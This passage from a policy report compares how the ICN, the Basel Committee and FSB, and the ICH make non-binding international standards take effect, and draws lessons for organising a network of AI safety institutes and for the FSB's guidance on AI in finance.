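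The American agencies have a smaller part in running the network than they recently did, but they have not left. According to ICN's *Statement of Achievements 2024/2025* (2025), the Justice Department co-chaired the cartel group that year and the FTC helped lead five projects. ICN's *Statement of Achievements 2025/2026* (2026) lists neither agency among the chairs of the five working groups. The Justice Department now co-chaired a framework on fair procedures, and the FTC was still helping to lead the project on enforcement cooperation. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sat on ICN's steering group. Some of the change is routine, since chairs rotate and projects end, so it is weak evidence of an American retreat.

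### What the lack of staff costs, and what it saves

The ICN has no permanent staff to remember what it has done and why, so it has relied on a few people. Its founders expected the chair to rotate every year, but Andreas Mundt, the head of Germany's competition authority, held the post from 2013 to May 2025, according to Bundeskartellamt's *ICN Annual Conference in Edinburgh* (2025). He had also been involved in creating the network. The current rules limit a chair to four years, which gives more people the opportunity to serve but makes it harder for one person to provide continuity. Some documents have also gone a long time without an update. The chapter on raids, for example, was not updated between 2009 and 2025.

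Follow-up has suffered more. In 2025 the group on dominant firms indefinitely postponed a series of webinars on putting its existing guidance into practice, though it may revive them if enough members are interested. Three agencies shared the job of promoting implementation across the network in 2024/25, but a later ICN list showed two of the three posts as vacant. In 2020 *Surveying the surveys*, by the lawyers Anderson and Culliford, was still suggesting ways for the network to use its survey data to encourage reform.

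A paid staff could have independently compared each country's law with the practices and kept asking about the gaps, but it could not have made a parliament amend the law. The Basel Committee's paid staff did not stop banks from winning looser treatment at home.

The network also depends heavily on agencies that can spare people. The FTC staff (2020) who wrote about the network's success had nearly 100 years of ICN experience between them, and their agency had taken part in dozens of projects. Few agencies can match this. Marvan (2025) wrote in *Chair Andrea Marvan's Vision for the ICN* that most members face some shortage of resources, which limits what they can contribute and how much they benefit. Marvan, who heads Mexico's competition authority and succeeded Mundt as chair, proposed fewer surveys and more joint projects to reduce the burden. English is the working language, and agencies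 that write in another language must pay for any translation.

On the other hand, the network was quick to set up. It began less than nine months after the Ditchley Park meeting, without waiting for governments to agree on a budget or a host country. No member can cripple it by withholding a large subscription, and other agencies can take over when one steps back. The FTC founded a group for the agencies' technology specialists in 2023, and Britain's authority took over the chair in 2025, held a second forum and formed four smaller groups on subjects such as algorithmic collusion. But Britain's authority is also a large agency from a rich country, so this does not show that the network could manage without such agencies.

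The savings are possible partly because other organisations do have staff. The ICN's new collection of training materials, for example, includes work by the OECD and UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body.

### Proposals for the AI institutes' network

Around the time the AI institutes' network first met in November 2024, three think tanks published advice on how to organise it. The British and American institutes were then doing most of the secretarial work informally, with help from other parts of their governments.

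In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) recommended a small secretariat. The countries with the most developed institutes, probably Britain and the United States, would hold permanent posts, and one to three more posts would rotate among other leading members. Joint funding, at first from voluntary contributions, would help pay for it. They argued that this would relieve the institutes that were keeping the network going, and that the secretariat should not become a centre of power.

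The Future Society's *Safer together* (2024) also favoured a secretariat, but compared three forms without choosing one. Rotating it between countries would share influence but risk shifting priorities and institutional "memory loss". Keeping it in one country would provide stability but might look biased. Housing it in an international organisation such as the OECD could offer legitimacy and a funding system, though the organisation's procedures might slow the network down.

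*The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, suggested that members meet regularly, perhaps every six months, and have influence in proportion to what they contribute. It made no recommendation on a secretariat, and it warned that rotating leadership can be ineffectual. Britain and the United States would probably have led under this plan too.

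The AI institutes' network has since come closest to the single-country form, with Britain as coordinator. Under the competition agencies' arrangement, one agency leads for a renewable two-year term and several others share the work, a compromise that none of the three proposed. A supporting agency that later takes the lead already knows the job, which should reduce the loss of institutional memory, and no country has a permanent claim to a post. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's plan would have given a permanent post to the American institute, which now lacks a permanent director.

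### The conditions the model relied on

An agency must already enforce a competition law to join the ICN, so officials who agree on a practice there can apply some of it themselves and use it to argue for legislation at home. Their jobs and salaries do not depend on the network, so it can survive on the time they contribute.

The network's most successful work was on subjects where members lost little by agreeing. A clearer reporting threshold saves an agency from reviewing irrelevant mergers even if no other country adopts it, so members have little reason to cheat. This fits Verdier's view that networks do well where interests converge. Companies and their lawyers also wanted simpler filings, and they supplied free expertise and support for reform.

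Little of this work was secret. Members could send drafts to more than 100 agencies and to outside lawyers, so they needed no secure system or vetted staff to handle them. The subject also changed slowly enough that a recommendation was still useful even if a country took years to act on it.

Finally, a few well-funded agencies lent experienced people for decades without a formal obligation. The model can still work if one of them does less, as long as another has the staff and interest to take its place.

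## How a non-binding standard comes to bind: banking rules

The competition agencies mostly agreed on practices that were easy for them to adopt. Bank supervisors had to agree on how much capital banks must hold, which is expensive for banks. The Basel Committee's first accord, in 1988, had no legal force, yet by the end of 1992 banks across the rich world were raising money or cutting back their lending to meet it. Most of the pressure to comply came from outside the Committee, through national law, investors and the authorities of countries where banks wanted to do business. These pressures have worked much less well for the latest rules, which the Committee agreed in 2017.

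### From a failed proposal to an accord

A bank's capital is mostly the money shareholders have put in and the profits the bank has kept. Losses reduce capital first, so a bank with more capital can lose more before its depositors and other lenders are at risk. Banks usually prefer to hold less capital than their supervisors would like, because shareholders expect a higher return than depositors do.

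In June 1974 the German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a bank in Cologne, after its trading partners had paid it Deutschmarks but before they had received the dollars it owed them in New York. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, set up the Committee later that year. It first worked out how countries should divide the supervision of banks that operated abroad, before it turned to capital.

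American politics put bank capital on the Committee's agenda. In 1982 Mexico announced that it could not service its debts, and the largest American banks had lent heavily across Latin America. Congress approved more money for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) the next year, but it also told regulators to enforce minimum capital levels and encourage other governments to strengthen their banks. American banks complained that Japanese rivals, which were growing fast with much less capital relative to their assets, would undercut them. In March 1984 Paul Volcker, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, asked the Committee to support an international standard, without success.

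The Federal Reserve then negotiated with the Bank of England alone, and the two published a joint proposal in January 1987. New York and London were the main centres of international banking, and a large bank could hardly stay out of either. If the American and British authorities applied their rule to foreign banks that wanted to expand there, other countries would face a standard they had not helped to write. Japan reached an agreement with them during 1987, and the Committee issued a draft for comment that December and published the final text in July 1988.

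Japan won an important concession that let banks count as capital 45% of the unrealised gains on their shares in other companies. Japanese banks had large shareholdings of this kind, often bought decades earlier at low prices. The accord covered internationally active banks and gave them until the end of 1992 to comply, with a lower target of 7.25% for the end of 1990.

### The 8% rule

The accord required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. To calculate its risk-weighted assets, a bank multiplies the value of each asset by a percentage based on its riskiness and adds up the results. The table applies the 1988 weights to a bank that holds $100m each of three kinds of asset.

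| Asset | Amount | Weight | Weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to companies | $100m | 100% | $100m |
| Home mortgages | $100m | 50% | $50m |
| Bonds of OECD governments | $100m | 0% | $0 |
| Total | $300m | | $150m |

The bank needed $12m of capital, which is 8% of $150m. At least half of that had to be core capital, chiefly shareholders' money and retained profits. The rest could include weaker forms, such as certain long-term debts that rank behind deposits. The $12m was 4% of the bank's unweighted assets. The requirement would have fallen to $4m if the bank had sold all its company loans and bought government bonds.

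The weights were crude. A bank needed $8 of capital for a $100 loan, whether the borrower was a solid multinational or a struggling start-up. Since riskier companies pay more interest, a bank could earn more on the same capital by selling its safest company loans and keeping the risky ones. But anyone with a bank's accounts could calculate how much capital it needed, and two supervisors using the same accounts would get much the same answer.

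### Shared safety, or a burden shifted to Japan?

On the usual reading, the accord solved the problem shown in the earlier table of strict and lax rules. The failure of one large bank could spread abroad, and a joint rule would make every country safer without putting any country's banks at a competitive disadvantage.

Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argued that the accord mainly moved costs from American banks to Japanese ones. American politicians wanted to satisfy both voters angry about bank rescues and banks that resisted expensive rules. An international standard let them do both, because it raised requirements at home while weakening foreign competition. On this account, Japan did not expect to gain from the agreement but accepted it because exclusion from New York and London would have been worse.

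Suppose a Japanese competitor holds the same assets as the bank in the table but has only $6m of capital. To comply, it must replace $6m of deposits with shareholders' money. If depositors accept 4% a year and shareholders want 10%, the change costs it $360,000 a year, or 0.12% of its assets. (The rates are invented, and the sum ignores tax and the possibility that a safer bank can borrow more cheaply.) That cost mattered because margins on loans to large companies were often a fraction of a percentage point.

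The order of events supports Oatley and Nabors's account. The others could have acted in 1984 if they had seen a shared gain, but the Committee moved only after the Anglo-American deal. The accord's results fit their account less well. John Wagster's *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks* (1996) used share prices around the announcements leading up to the accord to estimate that shareholders in Japanese banks gained roughly 30%. Investors apparently did not expect the accord to hurt these banks, though Japanese shares were rising fast at the time, which makes the estimate harder to interpret. The accord did squeeze Japanese banks after 1990, when the stock market fell and they lost the unrealised gains they had been counting as capital.

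Patricia Jackson and colleagues (1999) reported in *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour*, a review for the Committee, that the average capital ratio of major banks in the Group of Ten rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. They could not say how much of the rise the accord had caused. The safety argument explains why supervisors wanted more capital, but American and British pressure better explains why the other countries agreed when they did.

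### National law

The accord became compulsory for banks through domestic rules. In 1989 the European Community wrote the ratio into directives that obliged every member state to legislate. American regulators issued their own version the same year, and by the end of 1992 the other countries of the Group of Ten had applied the accord too.

American law also attached consequences to the 8% ratio. Under a 1991 act, a bank that fell below it was "undercapitalised" and had to submit a plan to restore its capital, and the law restricted its growth in the meantime. If the bank in the table writes off a $1m company loan, its capital falls to $11m and its weighted assets to $149m, so its ratio drops to about 7.4%. To get back to 8%, it can raise $920,000 from shareholders or move $11.5m from company loans into government bonds, which reduces its weighted assets to $137.5m. No international body has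 to intervene, because the bank's own supervisor already has the power to act.

This is the best-documented of the forces that make the standard binding, and it depends entirely on each government's willingness to legislate. Governments agreed to the 1988 accord under pressure and then carried it out fairly faithfully. Verdier called it a "major exception" to the poor record of attempts to raise safety standards in international finance.

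### Grades and reviews

The Committee did little to check its members' rules until after the financial crisis that began in 2007, but it has graded them since 2012. Officials from other member agencies compare a country's rules with the Basel text clause by clause, use data from its banks to judge how much each gap matters, and discuss the gaps with the national authority. The Committee then publishes a report with one of four grades: compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant.

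The Chinese and Brazilian authorities amended their rules during their assessments in 2013, and both received the top grade. In December 2014 the Committee gave the European Union the second-lowest grade, partly because EU law set lighter requirements for loans to smaller firms. The EU kept those lighter requirements and later extended them. Publishing grades seems to work on governments that want to prove their banks are sound, but it seems to work poorly on governments with large markets that have decided to deviate.

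The IMF and the World Bank have assessed national financial systems since 1999. Their teams use a broader text, the Committee's *Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision*, which covers matters such as whether a supervisor is independent and has the power to make a bank change course. The IMF has required regular assessments of the countries with the largest financial sectors since 2010. The United States completed its first only that year, after its banking system had nearly collapsed. An unfavourable report may embarrass a rich government, but the IMF has no loan to withhold from it. Poorer countries are more exposed to pressure from the IMF because they are more likely to need its loans.

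The Financial Stability Board (FSB) adds a third kind of review. Its predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum, began in 1999, when G7 finance ministers and central bank governors wanted officials from different parts of finance to share information after the Asian financial crisis. The Forum was small and had little authority. In 2009 the G20 leaders turned it into the FSB, added the large emerging economies and asked it to follow up on the reforms they had just promised.

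The FSB runs country reviews, which examine one member's progress, and thematic reviews, which compare all members on one subject. Officials from other members conduct both kinds of review, and the FSB publishes the results. Members must undergo these reviews, according to the FSB's *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms*, but they are not required to carry out the recommendations.

The FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025) was the interim report of a strategic study of its own monitoring, led by former chair Randal Quarles. Announcing the results, the FSB (2025) admitted that members had not carried out the G20 reforms fully, on time or consistently. In March 2026 the FSB (2026) went further, describing a slowdown and promising to identify its causes. *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) reported that the final review, which went to G20 ministers in October,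 considers whether the way the FSB designs its policies helps members implement them. A separate thematic review that month found gaps in members' arrangements for public funds that could temporarily support a failing bank. After some 15 years of monitoring, this record suggests that peer review is much better at finding gaps than at closing them.

### The list of big banks

Since 2011 the FSB has also published a yearly list of global systemically important banks, those whose failure would do the most damage worldwide. The list usually has about 30 banks. The Committee devised the scoring method, which measures a bank's size, its links to other banks, its cross-border business, its complexity and how hard it would be to replace. A listed bank has to hold extra capital of at least 1% of its weighted assets. At 1.5%, a bank with $1 trillion of weighted assets would have to hold an extra $15bn.

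Banks respond to the score. In 2015 JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, turned away big corporate deposits, partly to reduce its surcharge. But that was the American surcharge, which is higher than the Committee's for some banks. Here too, national rules bound the banks, and an international list gave regulators a shared starting point.

### Markets and host regulators

Two other groups can punish a bank or a country that falls short of the standard. One is the authorities of the countries where foreign banks want to operate. After the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, a fraudulent bank that had spread its business across many countries, collapsed in 1991, Congress told the Federal Reserve to check how a foreign bank's home country supervised it before letting the bank open a branch. A bank could now lose access to the American market because its home supervisor was lax.

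Japan's experience shows how much the 8% rule depended on banks wanting access to foreign markets. Japanese banks that operated only at home had to meet a ratio of just 4%. In the late 1990s, when bad loans had eaten into their capital, a number of Japanese banks closed their foreign operations so that the lower ratio would apply to them.

Investors and other banks are the second group. They may charge a weakly capitalised bank more or refuse to lend to it. In the 1990s foreign lenders charged Japanese banks extra for short-term loans, but they were reacting to doubts about the banks' solvency, not simply to a missed target. This pressure also depends on whether investors can trust the published ratio. In September 2008 Lehman Brothers reported a core capital ratio of about 11%, well above any minimum, a few days before it filed for bankruptcy.

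### When banks measure their own risk

The crude weights of 1988 encouraged banks to look for ways around them, and supervisors responded by making the weights more precise. From 1996 the Committee let banks use their own statistical models to set capital for trading losses. Its second accord, Basel II of 2004, extended this approach to ordinary loans. A large bank could use its own records to estimate how likely each borrower was to default and how much the bank would then lose, and a formula turned these estimates into a weight.

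This made banks' capital figures much harder to compare. Suppose the bank in the earlier table uses a model that gives its mortgages an average weight of 15% instead of 50%. Its weighted assets fall from $150m to $115m and its required capital from $12m to $9.2m, although it holds the same assets. The lower figure may be right, since mortgages in some countries rarely default. It may also reflect a short run of good years, or the bank's wish to hold less capital. A supervisor in another country can't easily tell which explanation is correct.

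In 2013 the Committee published tests of how large the differences were. For trading risk, it asked a group of large banks to calculate capital for identical hypothetical portfolios. Their results for the most diversified portfolio ranged from about €13m to about €34m. Much of the spread came from the banks' modelling choices, and some came from national supervisors, who impose different multipliers and restrictions on the models they approve.

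A second study, of ordinary lending, found that up to three-quarters of the differences in average risk weights across more than 100 banks came from real differences in what they held. To isolate the rest, the Committee had 32 banks rate the same borrowers. The banks mostly agreed about which borrowers were riskier but disagreed about how risky they were, especially for governments, other banks and large companies, which default so seldom that there is little data. If every bank had a true capital ratio of 10%, most would have reported a figure within one percentage point of that, but some outliers would have been off by about two points in either direction.

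Two percentage points is a lot when the minimum is 8%. Still, the second study is more reassuring than the first, and critics who cite only the trading results overstate the problem. The accord had harmonised the procedure but not fully the result, so every one of these banks could have been following its national law, and every country could have earned a good grade, while their capital figures meant different things.

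The third accord, Basel III, added cruder measures as a safeguard. One is a minimum ratio of capital to total assets, with no risk weights. Another, which the Committee agreed in December 2017, sets a floor for a bank's modelled total at 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. Under the simple 1988 weights, the floor for the bank in the example would be 72.5% of $150m, or $108.75m. If its model produced $90m, the bank would have to use the higher figure and hold $8.7m of capital instead of $7.2m.

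### The last Basel III rules

The floor is part of a package that American bankers call the "Basel III endgame" and the British call Basel 3.1. Members were due to start applying it in 2022, but the Committee moved the date to 2023 because of the pandemic. The three jurisdictions with the most important financial centres all missed the new date.

In July 2023 the American regulators made their first full proposal to implement the 2017 framework. It would have required some banks to hold as much as 20% more capital. Schroeder (2026), in *US regulators soften bank capital rules, freeing billions for lending and buybacks*, described the lobbying that followed as unprecedented. The lobbying won over many lawmakers and divided the regulators, and the plan was still unfinished when the Trump administration took office. On 19 March 2026 the agencies made what Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame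 Evolution* (2026) calls a second full attempt to implement the framework.

Together with related changes, the new version would instead cut the capital required of the largest banks by 4.8%, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026). The Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 to put the proposals out for comment, with Michael Barr, who had led the 2023 effort, voting against. He estimated that the eight most important American banks would need about $60bn less capital. Michelle Bowman, who replaced him as the board's head of supervision, said capital would remain "robust".

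A cut of this size does not by itself put the United States below the Basel minimum, because American requirements were stricter than the international text in some respects. The proposal would also make the largest banks use standard weights for lending, which would remove much of the variation found in the 2013 tests. It may therefore make banks' capital ratios easier to compare while also loosening the requirements. The rules were still proposals in late July 2026, when the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) welcomed them.

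The EU has gone furthest, applying its version since January 2025 except for the part on trading risk. It has postponed that part twice, most recently to January 2027, according to a legal briefing on JD Supra. Britain has also put off its start to January 2027. Both said they wanted to see what the United States would do, since their banks compete with American ones for the same trading business. The United States, whose pressure brought reluctant countries into line in 1987, has now given willing ones a reason to wait by delaying its own version.

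This is close to what Verdier predicted in 2013, when he wrote that tougher standards adopted after crises tend to "peter out over time". He also thought the system might gradually move towards more binding rules and international oversight, which has not happened so far. Capital rules for cryptocurrencies have followed a similar course. The Committee set a risk weight of 1,250% on holdings such as bitcoin, so a bank must fund the entire holding with capital (8% of 1,250% is 100%). The United States and Britain declined to apply the standard as written, and the Committee is now revising parts of it. That review was still under way at the Committee's November 2026 meeting, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026).

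### The Financial Stability Board and frontier AI

The FSB has recently begun to use its position to address AI, where it has much less to work with. It was responding to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and began gathering information about the model in April 2026. Bankers and supervisors worried that criminals could use such a tool to attack many institutions at once, or a technology supplier that many of them share.

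In June the FSB published a draft of 12 "sound practices" for how financial firms manage the AI they use. A bank should, for example, keep an inventory of its AI systems, rank them by risk, test them continuously and decide when a person must review a result. Despite its timing, the draft was mostly not a response to Mythos. The FSB said that the practices were not meant as an international standard and were not designed for the risks of frontier models, though some would help with them (Orrick, 2026).

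The FSB took the practices largely from what firms were already doing. Freas, Werry and Simon summarise the FSB's case studies in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*. One midsize bank cut the time for drafting a credit proposal from over a day to 15 minutes, but its tool extracted financial data correctly only about 80% of the time, so staff still had to check the data. Another bank postponed a new trading model because it did not reliably beat the old one. Several banks said that their AI suppliers told them little about training data or model design, while the banks remained legally responsible for the results.

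The final version came out on 15 October 2026. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reported that the FSB had strengthened the parts on agents. The FSB recommends that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. It dropped the draft's suggestion that firms could treat agents as "synthetic employees", warning instead that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The final text also warns about the risks of not adopting AI, such as a weaker ability to detect cyberattacks, in a passage quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

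Freas and her colleagues, who advise companies at the law firm Skadden, expect the practices to influence supervisors although no one is obliged to follow them. This is plausible because a bank supervisor deciding what good management of AI looks like needs a reference, and can ask a bank why it departs from this one. The process would take fewer steps than the accord's, since a supervisor can raise the matter in an ordinary examination without waiting for new legislation. But the text is too recent for there to be evidence that this is happening.

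Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, dealt with frontier models more directly in a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors at the end of August. He called their effect on cyber risk the most immediate concern and warned that such risks "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). He asked financial firms and their technology suppliers to prepare for simultaneous disruption at several firms (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*). He also asked governments to support the "safe and responsible" release of models as a priority.

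The FSB's members cannot meet the last request themselves. A bank supervisor can order a bank to improve its defences or its contracts, but it has no say over when Anthropic or OpenAI releases a model. The FSB's (2026) summary of the letter says that it is considering what steps it can take "within its mandate and expertise". Many countries have no rules on releasing advanced models, as Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20* pointed out, so for now there is often no national law through which an international text could take effect. The FSB does have the attention of finance ministers, which the AI institutes lack, and it has made AI one of its priorities for 2027.

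### The conditions the mechanism relied on

The 1988 text could become binding because the people who wrote it, or their governments, already had power over banks. Making it law meant putting a new number into a system that worked.

The rule also needed powerful sponsors. The United States and Britain controlled the two markets that banks could not do without, and they were willing to make entry conditional on meeting the standard. Congress wanted tougher rules, and American banks wanted foreign competitors to face the same ones. When the American industry and government later turned against higher capital requirements, the other large jurisdictions slowed down as well.

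Supervisors could calculate a bank's capital ratio from its accounts, compare it between countries and write it into law. As the Committee let banks estimate more of the inputs, outsiders could learn less from the ratio, and it took special tests on identical portfolios to show how much banks' figures differed. Banks had a continuing reason to care about the ratio because they borrow every day from people who can see it and lend elsewhere.

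Finally, banks could meet the accord's standard gradually. They had more than four years to raise capital or shrink, and a bank that fell slightly short was somewhat less safe but could still recover. Supervisors could therefore tolerate slow adoption and correct some mistakes in the next version of the rules, though the crisis of 2007 to 2009 showed how much damage mistakes could do when found late.

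## Whether industry takes part in writing the standards: medicines and medical devices

Banks tried to influence the Basel rules mostly from outside the Committee, through comment letters and lobbying. Drug companies, by contrast, belong to the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), the network that writes the rules for testing their products. Medical-device regulators once had a similar partnership with manufacturers, but in 2011 they replaced it with a forum in which only regulators decide. Some of the largest AI developers now want to set up their own standards body, so it matters what industry membership contributed to drug regulation and what limited its influence.

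### How regulators took the final say

Before 1990, a company with a new drug faced different testing requirements in Europe, Japan and the United States, and often had to repeat studies. In April 1990 the regulators of the three regions founded the ICH together with the three associations that represented their research-based drug companies. They wanted to cut duplicate tests on people and animals without lowering safety standards.

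At first, regulators and trade associations decided the standards jointly, with equal numbers of votes, according to *Transnational pharmacogovernance* (Wiktorowicz, Moscou and Lexchin, 2018). The industry's international federation housed the secretariat and initially paid for it. Critics objected that company representatives chaired committees that set regulatory standards.

According to an anniversary history (ICH, 2021), the steering committee gave regulators the final say over guidelines in 2012, but Wiktorowicz and colleagues date the end of joint decision-making to 2015, when the ICH became an association under Swiss law with an Assembly of all members. Lindström-Gommers (2016), the Assembly's chair, wrote in *ICH Reform* that the 2015 change was meant to separate the regulators' role in decisions more clearly from the companies' and to make the ICH less dependent on industry money.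 All members now pay fees.

The reform also opened the ICH to regulators from other regions and to makers of generic drugs. The ICH had 25 members and 43 observers in June 2026, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026). A regulator can join only if it has already implemented three guidelines, which cover how long drugs keep, how factories make active ingredients, and how companies run clinical trials. Members must then work through the remaining guidelines. The competition agencies' network requires much less of its members.

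### One guideline from proposal to law

The clinical-trials guideline, known as E6 or Good Clinical Practice, sets out what sponsors, doctors and ethics boards must do when they test a medicine on people, including how they obtain consent and keep records. The ICH published the first version in 1996. In June 2019 the Assembly endorsed the revision that became E6(R3), according to the law firm Plesner's *New version of ICH GCP Guideline E6(R3) on Good Clinical Practice*.

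Any member or observer can propose a topic. The Assembly tries to decide by consensus, and if it fails, only the regulators vote. As of 2021, it had never needed to vote.

In step 1, a working group writes a technical document. For E6(R3), the group included industry experts and officials from the EU, the United States, Japan, Canada and Switzerland, according to Sidley's *International Council Finalizes Modernized Global Good Clinical Practice Guideline* (2025). A rapporteur from the group leads the scientific discussion. Since the reform, a separate chair from a regulator has kept the group to its timetable and procedures. Members' lead experts, including those from industry, sign the finished document.

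In the first part of Step 2, all members of the Assembly, including the trade associations, confirm that there is enough scientific agreement to proceed. In the second, the regulators alone turn the document into a draft guideline, with or without changes, and adopt it for public comment. The ICH released the E6(R3) draft on 19 May 2023 (Eglovitch, 2025, *ICH adopts E6(R3) guideline on good clinical practices*).

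In step 3 of the ICH process, each regulator consults the public under its own procedures. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for instance, issued the ICH text as its own draft guidance. According to ISPE's *ICH Quality Guidelines*, companies outside the ICH can also comment, usually through an association. The working group then goes through the comments, and the regulators' experts sign the revised text.

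Step 4 is final adoption, and only the regulators vote on it. They adopted the principles and first annex of E6(R3) on 6 January 2025, according to ACRP's *The Impact of ICH E6(R3) on GCP* (2025). A second annex, on newer trial designs such as those patients can join from home, followed in June 2026.

Step 5 is national implementation, which the ICH leaves to each regulator. The EU applied the new text from 23 July 2025. *The ICH E6(R3) Guideline* (Kim and Livornese, 2025) gave that date when it was still unclear whether the FDA would endorse the final version. The FDA endorsed it that September. Sidley's *U.S. FDA's Adoption of ICH E6(R3) Good Clinical Practice* (2025) called the result the most significant modernisation of these rules in three decades. The EU will apply the second annex from January 2027, more than seven years after the Assembly endorsed the revision.

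Regulators control the last vote, but industry experts had been working on E6(R3) for almost four years before regulators first voted on the draft without them. A company has far more opportunity to shape a guideline in step 1 than it loses when regulators vote in step 4.

### What companies contribute

Companies run most of the trials and animal studies that the guidelines govern. They know what a test costs, how often it fails and which requirements overlap, and they own much of the relevant data. Theresa Mullin, an FDA official who then chaired the ICH's management committee, listed the involvement of both regulators and industry first among the keys to its success (Mullin (2019), in *Opportunities and Rewards of Reform*). The Canadian regulator Mike Ward made a similar point at a workshop summarised in the Institute of Medicine's *International Regulatory Harmonization Amid Globalization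 of Drug Development* (2013). He thought it even more important that the ICH had few participants, with similar technical ability, and that its regulators were committed to applying what they agreed.

Companies gained a standard format for approval applications, the common technical document, which the members agreed in 2000. A company presents its summaries and its evidence on quality, animal studies and clinical trials in the same order for every regulator, and only the administrative section differs by country. Regulators still make separate decisions and sometimes reach different ones.

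This looks like the earlier example of two agencies choosing a report format, where nobody gains by leaving the agreement. But most of the praise comes from people who worked in the ICH, and the effect of industry membership is hard to separate from that of the strong commercial reasons to agree.

Membership has not produced full uniformity either. Wiktorowicz and colleagues found that the rules for testing a drug before approval had converged much more than the rules for monitoring it afterwards. American companies, for example, had to report harmful reactions whether or not the medicine was suspected of causing them, while the European, Canadian and Japanese rules covered reactions it was suspected of causing.

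### Regulatory capture and the mouse test

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees at the public's expense. It can happen without bribery, because regulators depend on companies for information, meet their scientists often and may share their outlook, while the patients who bear the risk seldom know that a rule is changing. In 1955 the political scientist Marver Bernstein described a cycle in which an agency starts out zealous after a disaster, drifts towards the industry, and becomes zealous again after the next disaster.

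Cancer testing is the best-studied case of possible capture in the ICH. Clinical trials are too short to show whether a drug causes cancer over a lifetime, so regulators had long required companies to test new drugs on rats and mice for 18 to 24 months. By the late 1970s, North America, western Europe and Japan already had the same requirement. *Science, politics, and health in the brave new world* (Abraham and Ballinger, 2012) therefore argued that the ICH had nothing to harmonise here and was really seeking to lower the standard.

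Industry and the European regulators proposed dropping the long mouse study. The FDA refused to rely on one species, because drugs that cause cancer in several species are the most likely to endanger people. Under a 1997 compromise, a company could replace the long mouse study with a six-month test on mice genetically altered to develop tumours sooner, but it still had to run the long rat study.

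Nobody had validated the short tests for this purpose when the ICH approved them. Some 30 companies provided most of the funding for a programme that began afterwards, and all nine members of its steering committee came from industry. It tested six substances that cause cancer in people and 15 that do not. With that mix, the programme could show more about false alarms, which cost companies money, than about missed carcinogens, which harm patients. A former senior FDA scientist told Abraham and Ballinger that the regulators would have chosen different substances.

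In 32 tests of the six human carcinogens on the altered mice, 17 results were correct, nine were wrong and six were unclear. The American and European regulators still accepted the tests. Over the following years, companies submitted results from the most popular version of the test to the FDA for 17 drugs, and 16 were negative. Most of those 16 drugs tested positive in the long rat study and in laboratory tests for genetic damage. From the mid-2000s, regulators recommended using 25 mice for each sex and dose instead of 15.

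Abraham and Ballinger interviewed 53 people, mostly regulators, company scientists and academics, and read this history as capture followed by recovery. They argued that regulators later tightened the tests to protect their scientific reputation. Agencies and companies said instead that both sides were learning as the science developed. The tightening fits either account, but the makeup of the validation programme is harder to explain as learning. Abraham and Ballinger did not claim that capture was complete, and thought that the FDA had resisted more than the Europeans had.

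Whether patients were worse off is less clear. The 17-out-of-32 result is for the short tests alone. The rule paired them with a rat study, and a US government institute found that the combination did better. The UK government's *Alternatives to the 2-year Bioassay*, a paper on chemicals in general, cites analyses suggesting that one two-year rodent study is enough to identify a cancer hazard. If that is right, the old mouse study was mostly redundant and the rule was defensible, even though regulators reached it through a poor process.

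Earlier research on the ICH was more critical of the result. Abraham and Reed (2003) concluded in *Reshaping the carcinogenic risk assessment of medicines* that the ICH was speeding up drug development by weakening safety standards in cancer testing. They made a similar argument about toxicity testing more broadly in *Progress, innovation and regulatory science in drug development*. Figures from Wiktorowicz and colleagues support the claim that requirements fell. They list long-term animal toxicity studies at six months in both Canada and Japan, down from 18 months in Canada and 12 in Japan before the ICH. But a shorter study is a weaker safeguard only if the extra months would have revealed something, and the dispute is about how often they would.

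The ICH handled its next change to cancer testing better. Under a 2022 addendum, a company can argue from existing evidence that even the two-year rat study would add nothing useful. Before adopting it, regulators collected companies' predictions for particular drugs and compared them with the rat study results when those came in. van der Laan (2023), in *EMA commentary on the ICH guideline for testing for carcinogenicity*, gave animal use and cost as reasons for reconsidering the old requirement. Industry members of the working group wrote in *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study and weight of evidence assessments* that the change would save resources without compromising safety. Companies benefit from the change, but this time regulators had checked their predictions first.

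### Who speaks for patients

When the ICH began, its founding regulators decided that the World Health Organization was best placed to represent patients. International patient organisations can now apply to become observers, but observers have no vote and no automatic right to appoint experts to working groups. Anyone can comment on a draft, but they need to know that the consultation is open and be able to follow the technical text.

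Insiders disagree about whether this is enough. Fernand Sauer, who once ran the European Medicines Agency, wrote in the anniversary history that patient groups should take part directly, as they do on several of that agency's committees. Another contributor thought this would be difficult, because the guidelines are very technical and a group representing patients worldwide would be hard to find. The ICH has moved towards covering patients' views in its guidelines, and Swissmedic reported that a draft guideline on studies of patient preferences went out for comment after the Assembly's November 2025 meeting. Such a guideline covers how companies should ask patients what they value, but it does not give patients a say in ICH decisions.

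### Medical devices: regulators on their own

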